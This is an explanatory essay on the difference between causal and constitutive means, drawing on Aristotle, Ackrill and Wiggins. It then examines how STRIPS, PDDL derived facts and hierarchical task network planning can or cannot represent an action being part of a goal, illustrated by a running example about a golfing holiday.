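# Constitutive and causal means in formal models of goals

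## What it means for an action to be part of an end

In the philosophy of action, an end is what an agent acts for. It may be a state of affairs, such as being in good health, or an activity, such as playing the cello. A means is anything the agent does for the sake of an end, and it can be causal or constitutive. A causal means brings about something distinct from itself, as when taking an antibiotic clears an infection. A constitutive means serves the end by being part of it or by counting as it. Playing the slow movement is part of playing the sonata, and in a club that votes by show of hands, raising a hand counts as voting. The difference becomes important when computer scientists, economists and decision theorists have to specify a goal exactly, because many of their notations pair actions with the results that follow from them.

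Suppose Ana wants a good holiday. She books a flight to Faro in March and plays golf there in July. She does both for the sake of the holiday, but the booking causes her to be in Faro, while the golf is part of what she went for. If a friend asks why she is playing golf on a Tuesday morning, "I'm on holiday" is a good answer because it explains the golf as part of the holiday, without predicting what the golf will produce.

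The example adapts one from a 1974 lecture by J. L. Ackrill, an Oxford scholar of ancient philosophy, in which one putts because one wants to play golf, and plays golf for the sake of a good holiday. In a passage quoted in *John Lloyd Ackrill* (Judson, 2009), Ackrill describes putting and playing golf as "constituents of or ingredients in" golfing and the holiday respectively, not "necessary preliminaries". The flight is added here as an example of a preliminary. A part can have parts of its own, as golf does in Ackrill's chain, and a chain can also mix the two relations, as when Ana hires a car to get to the course, where she plays the round that is part of her holiday. Refinement is a useful neutral word for any step from a general end to something more specific to do, whether a cause of the end or a part of it.

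### Aristotle's phrase and two modern readings

In W. D. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, takes healing as the end, asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, and stops on reaching something to do now. Read this way, deliberation is a search through causes. But the Greek phrase that Ross renders as "means", *ta pros ta telē*, is broader than the English word. It more literally means things "toward", "conducing" or "pertaining" to ends, as Cammack (2013) explains in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*. It therefore covers a round of golf, which is part of a holiday, at least as well as a plane ticket, which helps bring the holiday about.

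Aristotle recognised ends that nobody reaches by producing something further. At the start of the *Ethics* he divides ends into activities and products apart from the activities that produce them. A ship is a product, while good action, he says later in the work, is its own end. Kim's *The Two Categorizations of Goods in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* translates and discusses a passage in Book VI where Aristotle writes that theoretical wisdom produces happiness in the way that health produces health, not in the way that medicine does, because wisdom is a part of virtue as a whole. He uses the same verb for both relations, which may be why readers so easily confuse them.

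Even reasoning about how to make something includes a non-causal step. Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, quotes a doctor's reasoning from the *Metaphysics*: since health is such and such, the body must be in a uniform state, and for that there must be heat, and so on back to something the doctor can produce. Müller classes this as thinking about production and warns against the common reading of it as a passage on deliberation. On either reading, the doctor must begin from what health is before asking how to bring anything about.

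Ackrill addressed a puzzle about *eudaimonia*, usually translated "happiness", though Ackrill thought "the best possible life" closer. Aristotle holds that people choose honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of eudaimonia. If "for the sake of" always means that one thing produces another, then eudaimonia must be something beyond these activities, perhaps a state of mind that they produce. In *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, the reprint of the lecture, Ackrill (1980) describes eudaimonia as "a life, not the reward of a life", and argues that "for the sake of" also covers the relation of part to whole. An activity can then be an end in itself and still be for the sake of the life that it helps to make up.

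David Wiggins made the same distinction within deliberation. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) says that "toward the end" can describe a procedure that causes a specific and settled end, as a cloak keeps off the cold or a drug relieves pain. It can also describe something whose existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". Ana's golf is a partial realization of a good holiday, and the whole week, with its golf, dinners and late mornings, is a total one. Because the causal sense requires a settled end, Ana has to work out what would be a good holiday before she can look for its causes. When she decides on golf over museums, she gets from an end to something to do without using any causal beliefs.

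Cammack objects to this reading of Aristotle. If deciding what counts as the end falls under "things toward the end", Cammack argues, then "deliberating about the end" has nothing to refer to, and a contrast that Aristotle repeatedly draws is lost. Cammack adds that when Aristotle reflects on what happiness is, he uses verbs like "search" and "define" and never the verb for deliberating. Cammack may well be right about the Greek, but the objection concerns only what Aristotle called deliberation. It doesn't affect the relation between the golf and the holiday, whatever we call the thinking that finds it.

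### Means as causes in recent philosophy

Philosophers commonly describe practical reasoning as resting on two premises, one about the end and one about the means. Anton Ford, in *On What Is in Front of Your Nose* (2016), observes that modern writers tend to treat the premise about means as a belief about what brings about what. Michael Smith says it concerns "the ways in which one thing leads to another", and John McDowell says it concerns "what can be relied on to bring about what". Ford finds little difference on this point between the followers of Donald Davidson and those of Elizabeth Anscombe, or between philosophers who invoke Hume and those who invoke Aristotle.

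Ford objects that the modern version of Aristotle's second premise has lost the particular people and things that an agent perceives, which Ford takes to be what the premise originally concerned. The modern version can also exclude beliefs about parts. Someone deciding whether to play golf could reason from the premise "A round of golf would be part of a good holiday." That is not a belief about what leads to what, so an account that admits only causal beliefs as second premises has to leave it out or rewrite it.

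The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) opens by defining a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. This definition does not rule out a part of an end as a suitable means. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, Sergio Tenenbaum describes a "classic" conception on which instrumental reasoning always connects something a person is doing with something else she is doing, such as making batter for the sake of making a cake. He contrasts this with decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. On the classic conception, the means and the end are both activities in progress, and making the batter is a stage of making the cake. If the end is instead the finished cake, making the batter is one of its causes.

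### Three tests and where they fail

An obvious way to tell a cause from a part is to count events. Booking the flight in March and being in Faro in July are two events. A round of golf during the holiday is the same event as the stretch of holiday it takes up, so it is a part of the holiday and not a cause of that stretch.

A part is not identical with its whole, however, so "distinct" here has to mean that the two do not overlap, and whether they overlap depends on where the end starts and stops. For some people the holiday begins with a drink at the departure gate, so the flight is part of it, though the booking is not. How Ana describes her end matters even more. If she says she really wants to feel rested by August, the golf is no longer part of her end but a causal means to it, like Wiggins's drug for pain. Redescribing any end as a later state of mind likewise turns all of its original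 parts into causes.

Another check is whether the action can succeed without the end following. Ana can book her flight successfully and the airline can still go on strike, but once she has played her round of golf, nothing further has to go right for that much of the holiday to exist. One problem with this check is that a part of an end can also succeed without the end following. Ana might play eighteen good holes and then spend five days in bed with food poisoning, so that the golf succeeds but the holiday is not a good one. The check therefore gives a clear answer only when the action counts as the whole end. For a mere part, one has to ask instead whether anything more must happen before the action makes its own contribution. Another problem is that a perfectly reliable cause leaves no gap between the action's success and the end. If airlines never cancelled flights and nothing else ever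 went wrong, booking one would still not be part of a holiday. In formal models where every action has a single certain effect, no action leaves such a gap.

Aristotle had a related test, which Judson describes in connection with an earlier article of Ackrill's, but it does not reliably separate constitutive means from causal ones. The test is whether someone who is doing something has already done it. Someone who is seeing London Bridge has already seen it, while someone who is building a house has not yet built it. Ackrill showed that the result depends on how the activity is described: anyone who is walking has walked, but someone walking from A to B has not yet walked from A to B. Similarly, on the fourth green Ana has played golf but has not yet played a round. The round is part of her holiday even though, like the house, it is unfinished.

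The third test, which comes from G. E. Moore, is whether Ana could have the end in full without the action. In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore discusses wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. He argued that a means and a part can both be necessary for a good thing to exist, but that removing the means would leave the good thing intact, while removing the part would leave something else. The means is necessary only because of the laws of nature. Under different laws, Ana might step straight from her kitchen onto the Algarve and have the same holiday without the flight, but no laws of nature would let her have a golfing holiday without golf.

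Moore's test works here only because Ana's end has been specified as a "golfing holiday". Her end as first stated was a good holiday, which she could have with tennis instead of golf, just as she could get there by train instead of flying. Applied to that more general end, the test makes the golf look as dispensable as the flight. The test also counts too many things as parts of an end. A holiday is time off, so nobody can have one without ordinary working weeks to take time off from. This follows from what a holiday is, not from natural law, yet the working weeks are not part of the holiday.

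None of the three tests is a definition, although all of them can separate the booking from the golf once someone has specified the end, fixed its boundaries and considered what each action itself contributes. A related formal test from causal modelling is whether someone could intervene to set the action and the end independently of each other.

### Actions that are both

On Tuesday evening, Ana practises a Schubert sonata on the piano that she will play for friends on Saturday. The practice causes a better performance, and it passes every test for a causal means: the practice and the performance are separate events, the practice could go well and the performance badly, and a sufficiently gifted sight-reader could play as well without practising. But Ana also wants a musical life, and an evening spent working on Schubert is part of that life. The same practice is a causal means to one end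 and a constitutive means to another, so we can classify an action as a cause or a part only in relation to a particular end.

Even when the end is fixed, an action can be both a constitutive and a causal means to it. Ana's practice on Tuesday is part of her musical life, and it also causes a later part of that life, Saturday's performance. A pill that gave her the same command of the sonata by Saturday would replace everything the practice causes, but not the evening at the keyboard. If Ana would regret losing that evening, her regret measures what the practice was worth to her as a part of her musical life.

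Aristotle's politicians are in a similar position. On Kim's reading of Book X of the Nicomachean Ethics, they aim at honours and at happiness for themselves and their fellow citizens, and they seek this happiness as something different from political activity. Kim points out that this happiness could still include political activity as one component.

The distinction between parts and causes is easy to confuse with two others. One is whether a thing has value "for its own sake", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses in defining intrinsic value. A part may have no value on its own, like the walk from the seventh green to the eighth tee in a round of golf. The other is whether a thing is required or optional, since both causes and parts can be either. Getting a passport is a required cause of Ana's holiday and reading a guidebook is an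 optional one, while sleep is a required part and golf is an optional part.

### The vocabulary of formal models

Six terms are enough to ask how a formal model would handle Ana's holiday.

- A **state** is a description of how things stand at one moment, usually a list of facts: Ana is in Faro, her clubs are in the car, she has a ticket home for Sunday.
- An **action** is something the agent can do in a state. The model describes it by the change it makes, so that booking a flight takes a state in which Ana has no ticket to one in which she has. If the effect is uncertain, the model lists several possible next states with a probability for each.
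- A **history** is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, *h* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₙ). Where the agent cannot see the full state, its observations take the place of the states.
- A **policy** is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. It may depend on the present state alone or on everything that has happened so far.
- An **outcome** is whatever the model treats as the result of a history. In the simplest case it is the final state, *s*ₙ.
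- A **utility** is a number that ranks outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. When the agent is unsure which outcome will follow, it compares averages, weighting each outcome's number by its probability.

An outcome-based formalism scores each history *h* by *u*(*o*(*h*)), where *o*(*h*) is the history's outcome and *u* assigns a number to each outcome. It scores a policy by the average score of the histories the policy might produce. Two histories with the same outcome therefore get the same score, whatever the agent did along the way, so an action can raise the score only by changing *o*(*h*).

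This seems just right for the flight, since Ana does not care how she came to have a ticket so long as she ends up in Faro. The golf is harder, because two versions of her week could leave the world in the same state on Sunday night, by every fact on the model's list, even though she played golf in only one of them. She would have the same tan, the same bank balance and the same good mood. If the outcome is the final state, the model cannot rank the week with golf higher, even though golf was part of what she wanted the week for. A modeller can always widen what counts as an outcome, but once it includes the entire history, calling a model outcome-based no longer rules anything out. How far each formalism has to widen it, and what it gives up by doing so, depends on whether a model that scores outcomes can represent "is part of" or only "leads to".

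## Goals as sets of states

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns a known starting situation into a wanted one. Its standard notation goes back to STRIPS, a program for planning a robot's movements. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a search through "world models", sets of logical statements about, for example, where the robot and the boxes are. The search succeeds when it reaches a world model in which the goal, also a logical statement, is true.

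One of their examples is the task "push a box to place b", which they wrote as ∃*u* (BOX(*u*) ∧ AT(*u*, *b*)). This formula is true whenever some box is at *b*, and it doesn't mention pushing. A robot could therefore satisfy it by carrying a box to *b*, or by doing nothing if a box was already there.

### How an action gets into a plan

In the simplest version of the notation, any fact missing from a state *s* is false. Each action *a* has a list of preconditions, pre(*a*), a list of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a list of facts that it makes false, del(*a*). An agent can perform *a* in *s* if every precondition is in *s*, and the next state is then

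*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A goal is a set of facts *G*. A plan is any sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and every fact in *G* is true at the end. The outcome of a history is therefore its final state, which has a utility of 1 if it contains *G* and 0 otherwise. Many planners also add up the costs of the actions and prefer plans with a lower total. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2024) adopts a definition in which costs are never negative, so a cost can count against playing golf but not in favour of it.

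Noor and Siddiqui also describe a traditional way of building plans that makes the role of each action explicit. The planner starts with a dummy action whose preconditions are the goal facts. It picks a precondition that nothing yet supports, finds an action that produces it, and draws a "causal link" from that action to the one that needs the fact. The new action has its own preconditions, so the planner repeats the step until a link supports every precondition and no other action can undo a linked fact before it is needed. If the goal is for Ana to be in Faro, the planner adds the flight because flying puts her there, then adds the booking because it provides the ticket that flying requires. In every refinement, the planner adds an action because it makes a needed fact true.

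Other planners search forwards from the starting state, and the definition of a plan allows them to include actions that aren't needed to reach the goal. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning, treats an action as unneeded if the remaining sequence is still a valid plan without it. This tests only whether the action's effects are needed, so an action that belongs in the plan for some other reason will be classed as unneeded.

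The notation puts even non-causal relations in causal form. For the club that votes by show of hands, a modeller would give the action "raise hand" the effect "Ana has voted", just as they would give "book flight" the effect "Ana has a ticket". In both cases, the effect is a fact on the action's add list.

### Encoding the holiday

Suppose Ana's holiday consists of one round of golf and one good dinner. A first model might list only the lasting changes that matter for getting her there.

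| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book flight | at home | has ticket | |
| Fly to Faro | at home, has ticket | in Faro | at home, has ticket |
| Play golf | in Faro | | |
| Dine out | in Faro | | |

Since "play golf" has no effects here, *s*′ = *s*, and deleting it from any plan changes neither the other states nor whether the plan is valid. A modeller could add effects such as "Ana has a tan" and include the tan in the goal. Golf would then be in the plan as a way of getting a tan, and an afternoon on the beach could replace it.

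The usual remedy is a record fact. The modeller gives "play golf" the effect "Ana has played golf", gives "dine out" the effect "Ana has dined out", and makes these facts the goal. The shortest plan now has four actions: book, fly, play and dine. Planning researchers use this device routinely. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an account of the 2004 International Planning Competition and its language, includes an example in which a single action, go-shopping, achieves the goal "to have completed the shopping". *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives a general method for forcing an action into a plan, which is to add a new fact, has_done_a, to both the action's effects and the goal.

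Using a record fact as the goal puts golf in the plan, but as the cause of something else. The fact "Ana has played golf" is a state that begins when the round ends and lasts for the rest of the model's history. It doesn't overlap with the round, so by the test of counting events the golf is a causal means to it. The activity Ana wanted falls between a state in which she has not yet played and one in which she has. Some versions of the language allow actions that take time, so a modeller can include a fact that is true only while Ana is playing. But that fact can't serve as the goal, because a goal has to hold when the plan is over.

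The goal also doesn't mention golf itself, only a fact that golf happens to produce. If the model contains another action with the same effect, such as signing a scorecard at the clubhouse, a plan that uses that action is equally valid. The modeller can leave such actions out, but this restricts her list of actions rather than the goal, and the restriction is lost if someone later adds one. (A later section discusses what an agent does when such substitutes are available.) A record fact is also either true or false, so a second round adds nothing to it. Work on task networks includes a formal proof of this limit.

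Planning researchers often want substitution. Noor and Siddiqui's method replaces stretches of a plan with others that serve the same purpose. In one example, a single lift carries two passengers in nine steps. Using a second lift for one of them and removing a movement that has become redundant cuts the plan to seven steps, which can be ordered more freely. The passengers want to reach the right floor and don't mind which lift takes them, but Ana cares whether she plays golf or signs a card.

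*Contrastive Explanations of Plans* uses two warehouse robots, Jerry and Tom, to illustrate a further difficulty. A user asks why Tom does not prepare a certain shelf, and the program answers by using a has_done fact to force that action into the plan. Tom detours to the shelf, prepares it and leaves, nobody puts anything on it, and the plan takes 23.004 units of time instead of 20.003. A user may well find this unsatisfying, so the paper offers a stricter encoding that requires a causal chain from the requested action to one of the original goals. In the resulting plan, Tom prepares the shelf, fetches a pallet, puts it on the shelf, picks it up again and delivers it, and the plan takes 29.003 units.

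*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* thus treats an action in a plan as either an idle addition or a cause of a goal. This is reasonable in a warehouse, where the only point of preparing a shelf is to hold pallets. If the same encoding were applied to Ana's golf, with dinner as the original goal, the golf would count as idle unless it helped cause the dinner, for example by winning her a restaurant voucher.

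### Facts that follow by definition

So far the goal has been a bare list, with nothing to connect the golf and the dinner to a good holiday. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, has a feature that can make the connection. A modeller may divide facts into basic facts, which actions change directly, and derived facts, which follow from the others by rules called axioms. For Ana the rule might be:

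good holiday ← has played golf ∧ has dined out ∧ ¬ill

The version of PDDL for the 2004 competition does not allow derived facts among an action's effects. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* explains that after each action, the planner discards all derived facts and applies the rules to the basic facts until nothing new follows. For example, if block A is on B and B is on C, then A is above both B and C. When the agent moves A to the table, the action's effects specify only what is on what and which blocks are clear. The planner then derives "B is above C" again, but not "A is above C", which no longer follows from the basic facts. Similarly, if Ana eats a bad clam after her round and her dinner, "ill" becomes true and "good holiday" no longer holds in the next state, although the description of eating clams does not mention holidays.

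Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005) give the fullest account of these rules in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*. In their semantics, a state consists only of basic facts, and the derived facts are the smallest set that the rules generate from it. Anything the rules do not generate is false. Rules may use the negation of a derived fact if the rules can be sorted into layers so that each negated fact is already settled in a lower layer. They point out that without derived facts, modellers have to write "supervenient properties which are just logical consequences of the basic ones" into the effects of actions. A supervenient property is one that cannot change unless something more basic changes.

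This looks very much like a constitutive relation inside a language of states. Once Ana has played and dined and is well, nothing further has to happen, and no time has to pass, for her to have had a good holiday. The planner cannot bring about the good holiday without the facts in its definition, or those facts without the good holiday. A rule can also leave a choice open. If the definition requires golf or tennis, a planner that chooses golf has used the definition to move from a general end to a more specific one, much as Wiggins described, before considering any causes.

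But the definition connects facts with other facts. Ana's golf still causes the fact "Ana has played golf", and only that fact is part of the good holiday. The model applies the constitutive relation too late, after the activity has been turned into a state. Signing the scorecard would still satisfy the definition, because the definition does not depend on how a basic fact came to be true.

A derived fact is not a reliable sign of a constitutive relation either. Thiébaux and colleagues list modelling an electricity network among the main uses of axioms. In such a model, a line counts as "fed" if a path of closed switches connects it to a power source. Most people would call the flow of current an effect of closing the switch. Moore's thought experiment about different laws of nature distinguishes the two kinds of relation. Under other laws, a closed switch might leave the line dead, but A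 would still be above C if A were on B and B were on C. PDDL uses the same syntax for both, so a modeller cannot tell from the model alone which derived facts are constitutive.

### Turning a definition into an action

Some researchers regarded derived facts as a convenience that a program could remove before planning began. An obvious way to remove one, which Thiébaux and colleagues trace to Gazen and Knoblock (1997), is to turn its rule into an extra action. The rule's conditions become the action's preconditions, and the derived fact becomes its effect. Ana's model would gain an action "make holiday good", available once she has played and dined and is well.

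This translation turns a part into a cause. It also creates a state in which Ana has played golf and dined out in perfect health but has not had a good holiday, because the extra action has not yet taken place. Thiébaux and colleagues show that such intermediate states can produce wrong answers. In their example, an action makes *a* true, a rule derives *b* from *a*, and the goal is to have *a* without *b*. No plan should achieve this goal, but after the translation one does, by performing the action and stopping before the step that would add *b*.

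Their own translation handles the rules by adding two actions. One applies all the rules in a layer, and the other checks whether anything new has followed. An action that depends on a derived fact can go ahead, and a goal that contains one counts as reached, only after a check has found nothing new. Ana's plan has to run both actions twice, once to derive "good holiday" and once to confirm that nothing else follows, so it grows from four steps to eight. The translation is correct in that the new task has a plan exactly when the old one has.

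The price can be much higher in a larger model. With *n* layers of rules and *d* possible derived facts, a plan of length *ℓ* can grow in the worst case to

*ℓ* + (*ℓ* + 1)(3*n* + *d*).

The troublesome term is *d*, because a derived relation among *k* objects has *mᵏ* possible instances in a world of *m* objects. A three-place relation over ten objects adds 1,000 to *d*.

### The cost of any translation

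Thiébaux and colleagues proved that no translation can avoid this growth in every case unless EXPTIME = PSPACE, which researchers think is unlikely. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and PSPACE is the class that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the two classes differ, any translation that preserves whether a plan exists must, in the worst case, make either the domain description or the plan grow faster than any polynomial, even if the translation has unlimited computing time. In the paper's introduction, they describe the growth as exponential, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

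The proof relies on how much computation it can take to evaluate a definition within a single step. For each size *n*, Thiébaux and colleagues wrote a planning domain with only one action, whose precondition is that an alternating Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can branch, accepts its input. In some configurations the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and in others only if all of them do. Whether a configuration is accepting therefore depends on whether later ones are, and a set of recursive rules can express this definition. The initial state describes the machine and its input, and a one-step plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. For machines that use no more memory than their input takes up, deciding whether they accept is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME.

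Without derived facts, it is easier to decide whether a plan of polynomial length exists. A program can guess a plan and check it step by step, using only polynomial memory. Suppose a translation could produce, for each *n*, one domain of polynomial size that worked for every machine and input up to size *n*. A program given that domain could solve all the corresponding EXPTIME problems in polynomial memory. By an earlier result of Karp and Lipton, EXPTIME and PSPACE would then be equal.

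Ana's rule doesn't cause the problem because it isn't recursive. The proof needs recursion, meaning a derived fact whose definition refers back to itself. Thiébaux and colleagues proved that non-recursive rules of a standard form can be translated quickly without changing the length of plans. The translation replaces each derived fact with its definition, so the goal "good holiday" becomes "has played golf, has dined out and is not ill". This adds no action and turns nothing into a cause.

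Recursive definitions are ordinary, however. For example, A is above C if A is on C or on something that is above C. "Part of" also needs a recursive definition if a model must handle chains of any length, like Ackrill's chain in which putting is part of golf and golf is part of the holiday. A modeller can write out every case instead if she knows that her chains have at most, say, three links.

### The cost in practice

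To see how much this mattered for an actual planner, Thiébaux and colleagues compared two ways of using FF, a program that searches forwards from the initial state. In one, they extended FF to handle axioms directly. The extended planner applies the axioms automatically after each ordinary action, and counts only ordinary actions when it estimates the distance to the goal. In the other, they ran the original FF on tasks from which their translation had removed the axioms. These are the results for six electricity networks, where the problem was to restore power after a fault.

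| Network | Lines | Time with axioms (s) | Time translated (s) | Steps with axioms | Steps translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 5 | 36 |
| Small rural | 7 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 6 | 44 |
| Simple | 7 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 7 | 50 |
| Random | 9 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 7 | 61 |
| Simplified rural | 11 | 0.68 | 7.81 | 6 | 44 |
| Rural | 26 | 9.67 | 469.11 | 6 | 76 |

On the largest network, the translated task took almost 50 times as long, and most of the steps in its plan were bookkeeping. The extended planner was also clearly faster in five of six versions of a block-stacking problem. In a third domain, finding errors in communication protocols, translation still increased running times considerably, even though none of the definitions was recursive and the translated plans were only a little longer.

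Writing definitions out was not always practical. When Thiébaux and colleagues directly substituted the non-recursive definitions in the block-stacking version with four actions, the formulas became so complicated that FF could not handle more than four blocks. The theorem guarantees that such definitions can be written out compactly, but direct substitution does not produce that compact form.

These figures are for one planner and one translation, on problems not chosen to show the worst case. The extended FF searches and estimates distance differently from the original, and the effects of these two changes were not measured separately. However, results from the 2004 competition are consistent with these figures. Several planners solved every electricity problem stated with axioms. Two planners attempted the translated versions. One solved only some of the smallest problems, and the other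 solved problems up to about half the largest size.

### Rewriting one definition as another

A modeller may also want to keep her definitions but put them in a simpler form. Official PDDL does not let a rule use the negation of a derived fact, so a rule for "disappointing holiday" could not include the condition "not a good holiday". Many planning researchers use the more liberal layered rules instead. In *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic*, Grundke and Röger (2026) proved that the two versions can express exactly the same things and gave a procedure for removing the negations. The procedure introduces new derived facts that compare the stages at which the rules generate other facts, and uses them to identify the facts that the rules never generate. It runs in polynomial time and leaves plans the same length, but the additional facts may be too many for planners that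 list every instance of a relation in advance.

Grundke and Röger also found definitions that cannot be simplified, however many rules are used. For example, a player can force a win from a position if she has a move after which every reply by her opponent leaves her in a position from which she can force a win. PDDL can state this rule directly, but stratified Datalog, a simpler language in which each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", cannot express every definition of this kind. Thiébaux and colleagues had wrongly assumed that such a rewriting was always possible. The theorem about translation still holds because its proof uses only rules that are already in the simple form.

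A modeller can therefore turn definitions into causes without losing any plans, provided she adds enough bookkeeping to keep the whole consistent with its parts. She has no reason to do this for a definition like Ana's, since writing it out adds almost no length. For recursive definitions, the descriptions or plans may become too large to be practical. This result about size holds for electricity flowing through switches as much as for blocks in a tower, so we can't conclude from it that being part of something is a different relation from causing it.

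## Goals as tasks to be carried out

A STRIPS goal describes the state that should hold when the plan ends, so it can represent playing golf only as a fact that the game leaves behind. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning lets a modeller specify playing golf itself as a task. The planner starts with tasks, such as "have a holiday", and replaces each one with more specific tasks until only actions remain. This approach dates from the 1970s, and one motive for it was to bring AI planning closer to project management and scheduling techniques.

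Researchers built many such planners before anyone had fully worked out what counts as a correct plan for one. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, supplied a precise definition. States and actions work much as they do in STRIPS, but a planning problem now specifies tasks, which come in three kinds:

- A primitive task, do[*f*], is a single action.
- A goal task, achieve[*l*], is to make the fact *l* true.
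- A compound task, perform[*t*], is an activity that may involve several other tasks.

A task network is a collection of tasks with a formula that constrains them. The formula can require one task to come before another, or require a fact to hold just before a task, just after it, or throughout the time between two tasks. It doesn't have to refer to the final state. Each task has its own label, so the same task can appear more than once.

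The modeller also writes methods. A method is a pair (α, *d*), where α is a compound or goal task and *d* is a task network, and it means that one way to carry out α is to carry out everything in *d* without violating the constraints. Planning then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a task in the network that is not yet an action.
2. Choose a method for it.
3. Replace the task with the method's tasks, and add the method's constraints to the network.
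4. When only actions remain, look for an order in which every action's preconditions hold and every constraint is satisfied.

Only a sequence that this procedure can generate counts as a plan. Erol and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that needs to be in New York and has no driving licence. A STRIPS planner could have the agent take lessons, get a licence and drive there. In an HTN model, the modeller can make driving available only to agents who already have a licence. This excludes the plan that starts with lessons, even though it would get the agent to New York.

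### Building a house and having one

Erol and colleagues use a house to explain how compound tasks differ from goals. Building a house involves steps such as laying the foundation and putting up the walls. An agent who buys a house achieves the goal of having one. Even if it is identical to a house another agent built, the buyer has not carried out the task of building a house, because "the agent must build it himself".

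Their other example is a round trip to New York. It is hard to express as a single goal about the final state, because the traveller finishes where they started, and an agent could satisfy the goal of being at home by staying there. A companion report, *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994), repeats both examples and adds that tasks, unlike STRIPS actions, are "ends by themselves", which an agent does not carry out for their effects on the world.

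Ana's holiday is also a round trip, and three methods are enough to plan it.

| Task | Replaced by |
|---|---|
| Have a holiday | Get to Faro, play a round, dine out, fly home |
| Get to Faro | Book flight, fly to Faro |
| Play a round | Play the front nine, play the back nine |

The constraints require Ana to get to Faro first and fly home last, to book before flying out, and to play the front nine before the back nine. One possible plan is to book, fly out, play the front nine, play the back nine, dine and fly home. The golf and the dinner have no fixed order, so Ana could also dine before playing. She could also dine between the ninth and tenth holes, because the planner may interleave parts of different tasks unless a constraint forbids it.

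This model needs no record fact, because golf can be in every plan even if it leaves every fact on the list unchanged. Signing a scorecard at the clubhouse is no longer a substitute, whatever effects the modeller gives it, because the method requires the two nines themselves and not a fact that they produce. Adding another action to the model would not remove the requirement to play. Only adding another method for "play a round" would weaken it, and that would amount to changing what counts as a round in the model.

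The drawback is that the planner can use only actions that come from its methods. If the airline loses Ana's clubs and no method includes renting a set, the planner will fail to find a plan for her holiday, even if the golf course rents clubs. Some planners therefore allow task insertion, which means they may add actions that do not come from a method.

### What each formalism can demand

Erol and colleagues proved that not every HTN problem can be restated in STRIPS with the same plans. This refuted the view, once held by some researchers, that compound tasks are only an "efficiency hack", a way to guide the planner's search. Later work compared exactly which sets of plans each formalism can express.

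*Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2014) treats each action as a letter and each plan as a word. All the plans for a problem then make up a formal language, and one can ask which languages a given kind of planning problem can generate. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to STRIPS.

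Their central result about STRIPS has a short proof. Suppose Ana performs an action *a* in state *s*₀ and then immediately repeats it. By the STRIPS update rule, the first performance leads to *s*₁ = (*s*₀ \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), and the second to *s*₂ = (*s*₁ \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

No fact in del(*a*) is in *s*₁ unless it is also in add(*a*). Repeating the action therefore deletes only facts that it then adds back, and the rest of add(*a*) is already in *s*₁. So *s*₂ = *s*₁, and further repetitions don't change the state either.

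Suppose that Ana wants to play at least two rounds of golf. The sequence "golf, golf" should be a plan, but "golf" alone should not. If "golf, golf" is a plan, the first round must be possible in *s*₀ and the goal must hold in *s*₂. Since *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the same state, the goal also holds after one round, so "golf" is a plan too. STRIPS therefore cannot represent the goal of playing at least twice, whichever record facts the modeller chooses.

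A modeller could avoid this by splitting golf into two actions, "play first round" and "play second round". Höller and colleagues rule this out in their comparison because several of the classes would become identical if modellers could rename actions afterwards. In practice, it is an easy fix when the number of rounds is small and known in advance.

STRIPS also cannot exclude a single order. Suppose Ana wants to play golf, dine out and visit a museum, once each, in any order except golf, dinner, museum. Höller and colleagues proved that any STRIPS problem that accepts the other five orders has to accept this one as well:

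- Each activity comes first in some accepted order, so each is possible at the start.
- Dinner directly follows golf in one accepted order, so golf does not remove anything that dinner needs.
- The museum directly follows golf in one accepted order and dinner in another, so neither removes anything that the museum visit needs. Ana can therefore carry out the unwanted order.
- Each activity comes last in some accepted order, so none of them removes a goal fact. The unwanted order therefore reaches the goal.

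An HTN modeller can simply write five methods, one for each acceptable order.

Together, the two papers rank the formalisms in a strict order of expressiveness. Each formalism in the table can pick out every set of plans that the ones above it can, and its example is a demand that the formalism in the row above cannot express.

| Formalism | Sets of plans it can pick out | Example |
|---|---|---|
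| STRIPS | Some regular sets | Golf at least once |
| Task networks with task insertion | More regular sets, but not all | Golf at least twice |
| STRIPS with conditional effects | All regular sets | A number of rounds divisible by three |
| Task networks with all tasks in a fixed order | All context-free sets | Some number of rounds, then the same number of dinners |
| Unrestricted task networks | Some context-sensitive sets | Equal numbers of rounds, then dinners, then walks |

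A set of plans is regular if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise its members by reading them one action at a time. A set is context-free if a grammar can generate it by repeatedly replacing one symbol with a string of symbols, much as a method replaces a task. Context-sensitive sets come from a more powerful type of grammar, in which a replacement can depend on the neighbouring symbols.

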